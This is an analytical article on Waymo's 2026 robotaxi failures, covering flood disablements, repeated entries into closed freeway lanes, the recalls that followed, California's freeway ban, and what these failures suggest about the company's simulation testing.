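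A second car was disabled at another junction, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road before pausing service at about 11 a.m. It had therefore begun taking precautions, but too late to keep at least two cars from being disabled.

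The following week, Waymo paused Bay Area rides in advance, starting on 23 November, because forecasters expected more storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing rides reliably keeps robotaxis out of floods, but it leaves the city without them whenever a big storm is forecast.

Around the same time, the Bay Area had a tornado warning in Santa Cruz County and waterspouts near San Francisco, according to ABC7 storm coverage that The Machine Record lists among its sources. The simulated tornado in Waymo's February demonstration is therefore less far-fetched for a Californian taxi service than it looks. But Waymo's trouble on 18 November came from flooded streets.

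### Twenty-four entries into closed lanes

The freeway failures were more frequent than the flood failures, and they continued after Waymo tried to fix them. The first two rows of this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The last two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), which are press accounts of the November recall, 26E086.

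| Date in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Made a further update on 6 November |
| 9 November, San Francisco Bay Area | 3 | Stopped freeway rides and filed a recall |

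The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all fifth-generation cars that can drive on freeways without a human. Rivers gives 4,488 for each of the two recalls Waymo filed in November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, one press report gave 3,871 for the November recalls. That is the June figure, so a reporter may have carried it over by mistake.

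Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on just three days, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. One would expect this clustering when every car runs the same software, and it means the entries may represent far fewer than 24 different situations.

### Missed signs and wrong priorities

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into roadworks. The authorities had planned these closures, so an accurate list of closed ramps could have kept the cars away even if they had missed every sign. Engineers don't need to generate video to test whether the routing software avoids the ramps on such a list.

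In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car might, for example, move away from a merging truck and treat the gap between two cones as free space. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told reporters that "the Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026).

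A realistic simulator would help most with the recognition failures. At 100 metres, neighbouring lidar columns in Waymo's public research dataset are about 24 centimetres apart, so a cone 35 centimetres wide would appear in only one or two of them. A car travelling at 65 mph would reach that cone in 3.4 seconds. If the World Model blurred the cone into the road or made it slightly too easy to see, the test result could be wrong. The lidars on Waymo's current cars may have finer resolution, but a distant cone is still a small target.

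Signs could also be difficult to simulate. An engineer who types "Ramp closed" will probably get a readable sign, but real closure signs may be dirty, badly lit or partly hidden behind a truck. The test would have to include signs like these too.

To find wrong priorities, by contrast, engineers have to put two hazards in the same scene and time them so that avoiding one makes the other harder to avoid. The surrounding traffic also has to respond to the car. A simulator could do this with simple boxes for the vehicles and cones, as long as the vehicles moved realistically. Choosing which hazards to combine is difficult, because a car that handles a line of cones perfectly on an empty freeway may still cross it when a truck merges.

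Some of the cars also kept driving at speed inside the construction zone. A rollout that starts with the car already behind the cones can test whether the car detects the construction zone and slows down. Engineers could run this test without knowing how the car got there.

Waymo's June update addressed all of these problems. It helped the car recognize construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

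### Eight more entries after the fix, then three more

Eight cars entered closed lanes in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The June update did not stop cars from entering closed lanes. It may have made entries rarer per mile, but an outsider can't tell without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

On 6 November, Waymo made another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall report that Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

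Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this incident to 5 November, the day before the update, in which case it would not be evidence against the update. But Rivers gives 9 November, based on the recall documents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the incident in the previous week, which fits the 9th.

These failed fixes are better evidence about Waymo's testing than the original failures, which may only mean that nobody had thought of those situations. By June, Waymo had at least 13 recorded examples of cars entering closed lanes and had stated their causes. If it tested the updates in its simulator, as it says it does with such changes, either the tests didn't include closures like those in October, or the simulated closures were easier than the real ones.

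Other explanations are possible. The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests the November update was meant mainly to steer cars away from closures, so it may have failed because Waymo's information about closures was incomplete. Waymo may also have known the fix was partial and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

Something similar may have happened with school buses. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

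### California's freeway ban and Waymo's reply

The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

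Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other markets, but continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them properly, so a better score on detecting cones wouldn't be enough.

Waymo replied that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving and that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame. According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company filed recall 26E086 on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal. In June it had stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had told regulators itself, as eWeek reported in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

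No injuries were reported in any of the 24 entries or in the San Antonio floods, where both cars were empty, but 24 entries are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each entry had a chance h of injuring someone, the chance of 24 entries without an injury would be (1 − h)²⁴, which is 5% when h is about 12%. The record is therefore compatible with an injury in as many as one entry in eight, and the true upper limit is higher because the entries were not independent. The DMV had good reason to act before someone got hurt, even though Waymo's overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers.

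The description "largely isolated" is harder to defend. Three groups of entries on three days might be isolated incidents, but eight more over five weeks, after a recall meant to prevent them, look like a continuing fault.

### Ordinary hazards and exotic ones

Rivers complains that Waymo's cars struggled with things people "manage pretty reliably", such as obeying a police officer and not overtaking on the shoulder. For example, the second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions at a junction, and then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

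The events of 2026 support the view that common hazards deserve more attention than exotic ones. None of Waymo's 14 demonstration scenes showed a closed lane, a line of cones or an officer directing traffic. Waymo did simulate a flood two months before the accident, but not on the kind of road involved in this defect.

The World Model might still be useful for these ordinary hazards, because engineers can also use it to change a recorded scene. They could vary the cone spacing, lighting and merging traffic in the log from 18 May, then see which changes make the car drive into the closed lane. Unlike most Carcraft runs, these rollouts would test recognition and decision-making together.

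### What the failures can reveal about the simulator

Waymo hasn't said whether it had simulated a flood on a 40 mph road or a freeway closure before its cars encountered them. This leaves at least three possibilities for each failure. Waymo may never have run the test. The car may have failed in simulation, and Waymo may have released the software anyway because it thought the situation too rare to matter. Or the car may have passed because the simulation was unrealistic, which is the only one of the three that would be the simulator's fault.

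The public record is also one-sided. If engineers fixed a fault they found in a simulated flood or fire, nobody outside Waymo would hear about the accident they prevented. Some faults would still appear in recall reports whether the simulator found nine in ten or none. To judge the simulator, an outsider would need to know how many faults Waymo found in simulation and later confirmed on a test track or in real logs.

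Waymo could use the 24 entries to check the World Model directly. Its engineers could recreate each closure, run the version of the software that drove into it, and see whether the simulated car also drives into it. If the simulated car stops at the cones, the simulator is missing whatever confused the real one. The engineers would also need to recreate closures that the cars handled correctly, because a simulator that made every closure confusing would reproduce all 24 failures too.
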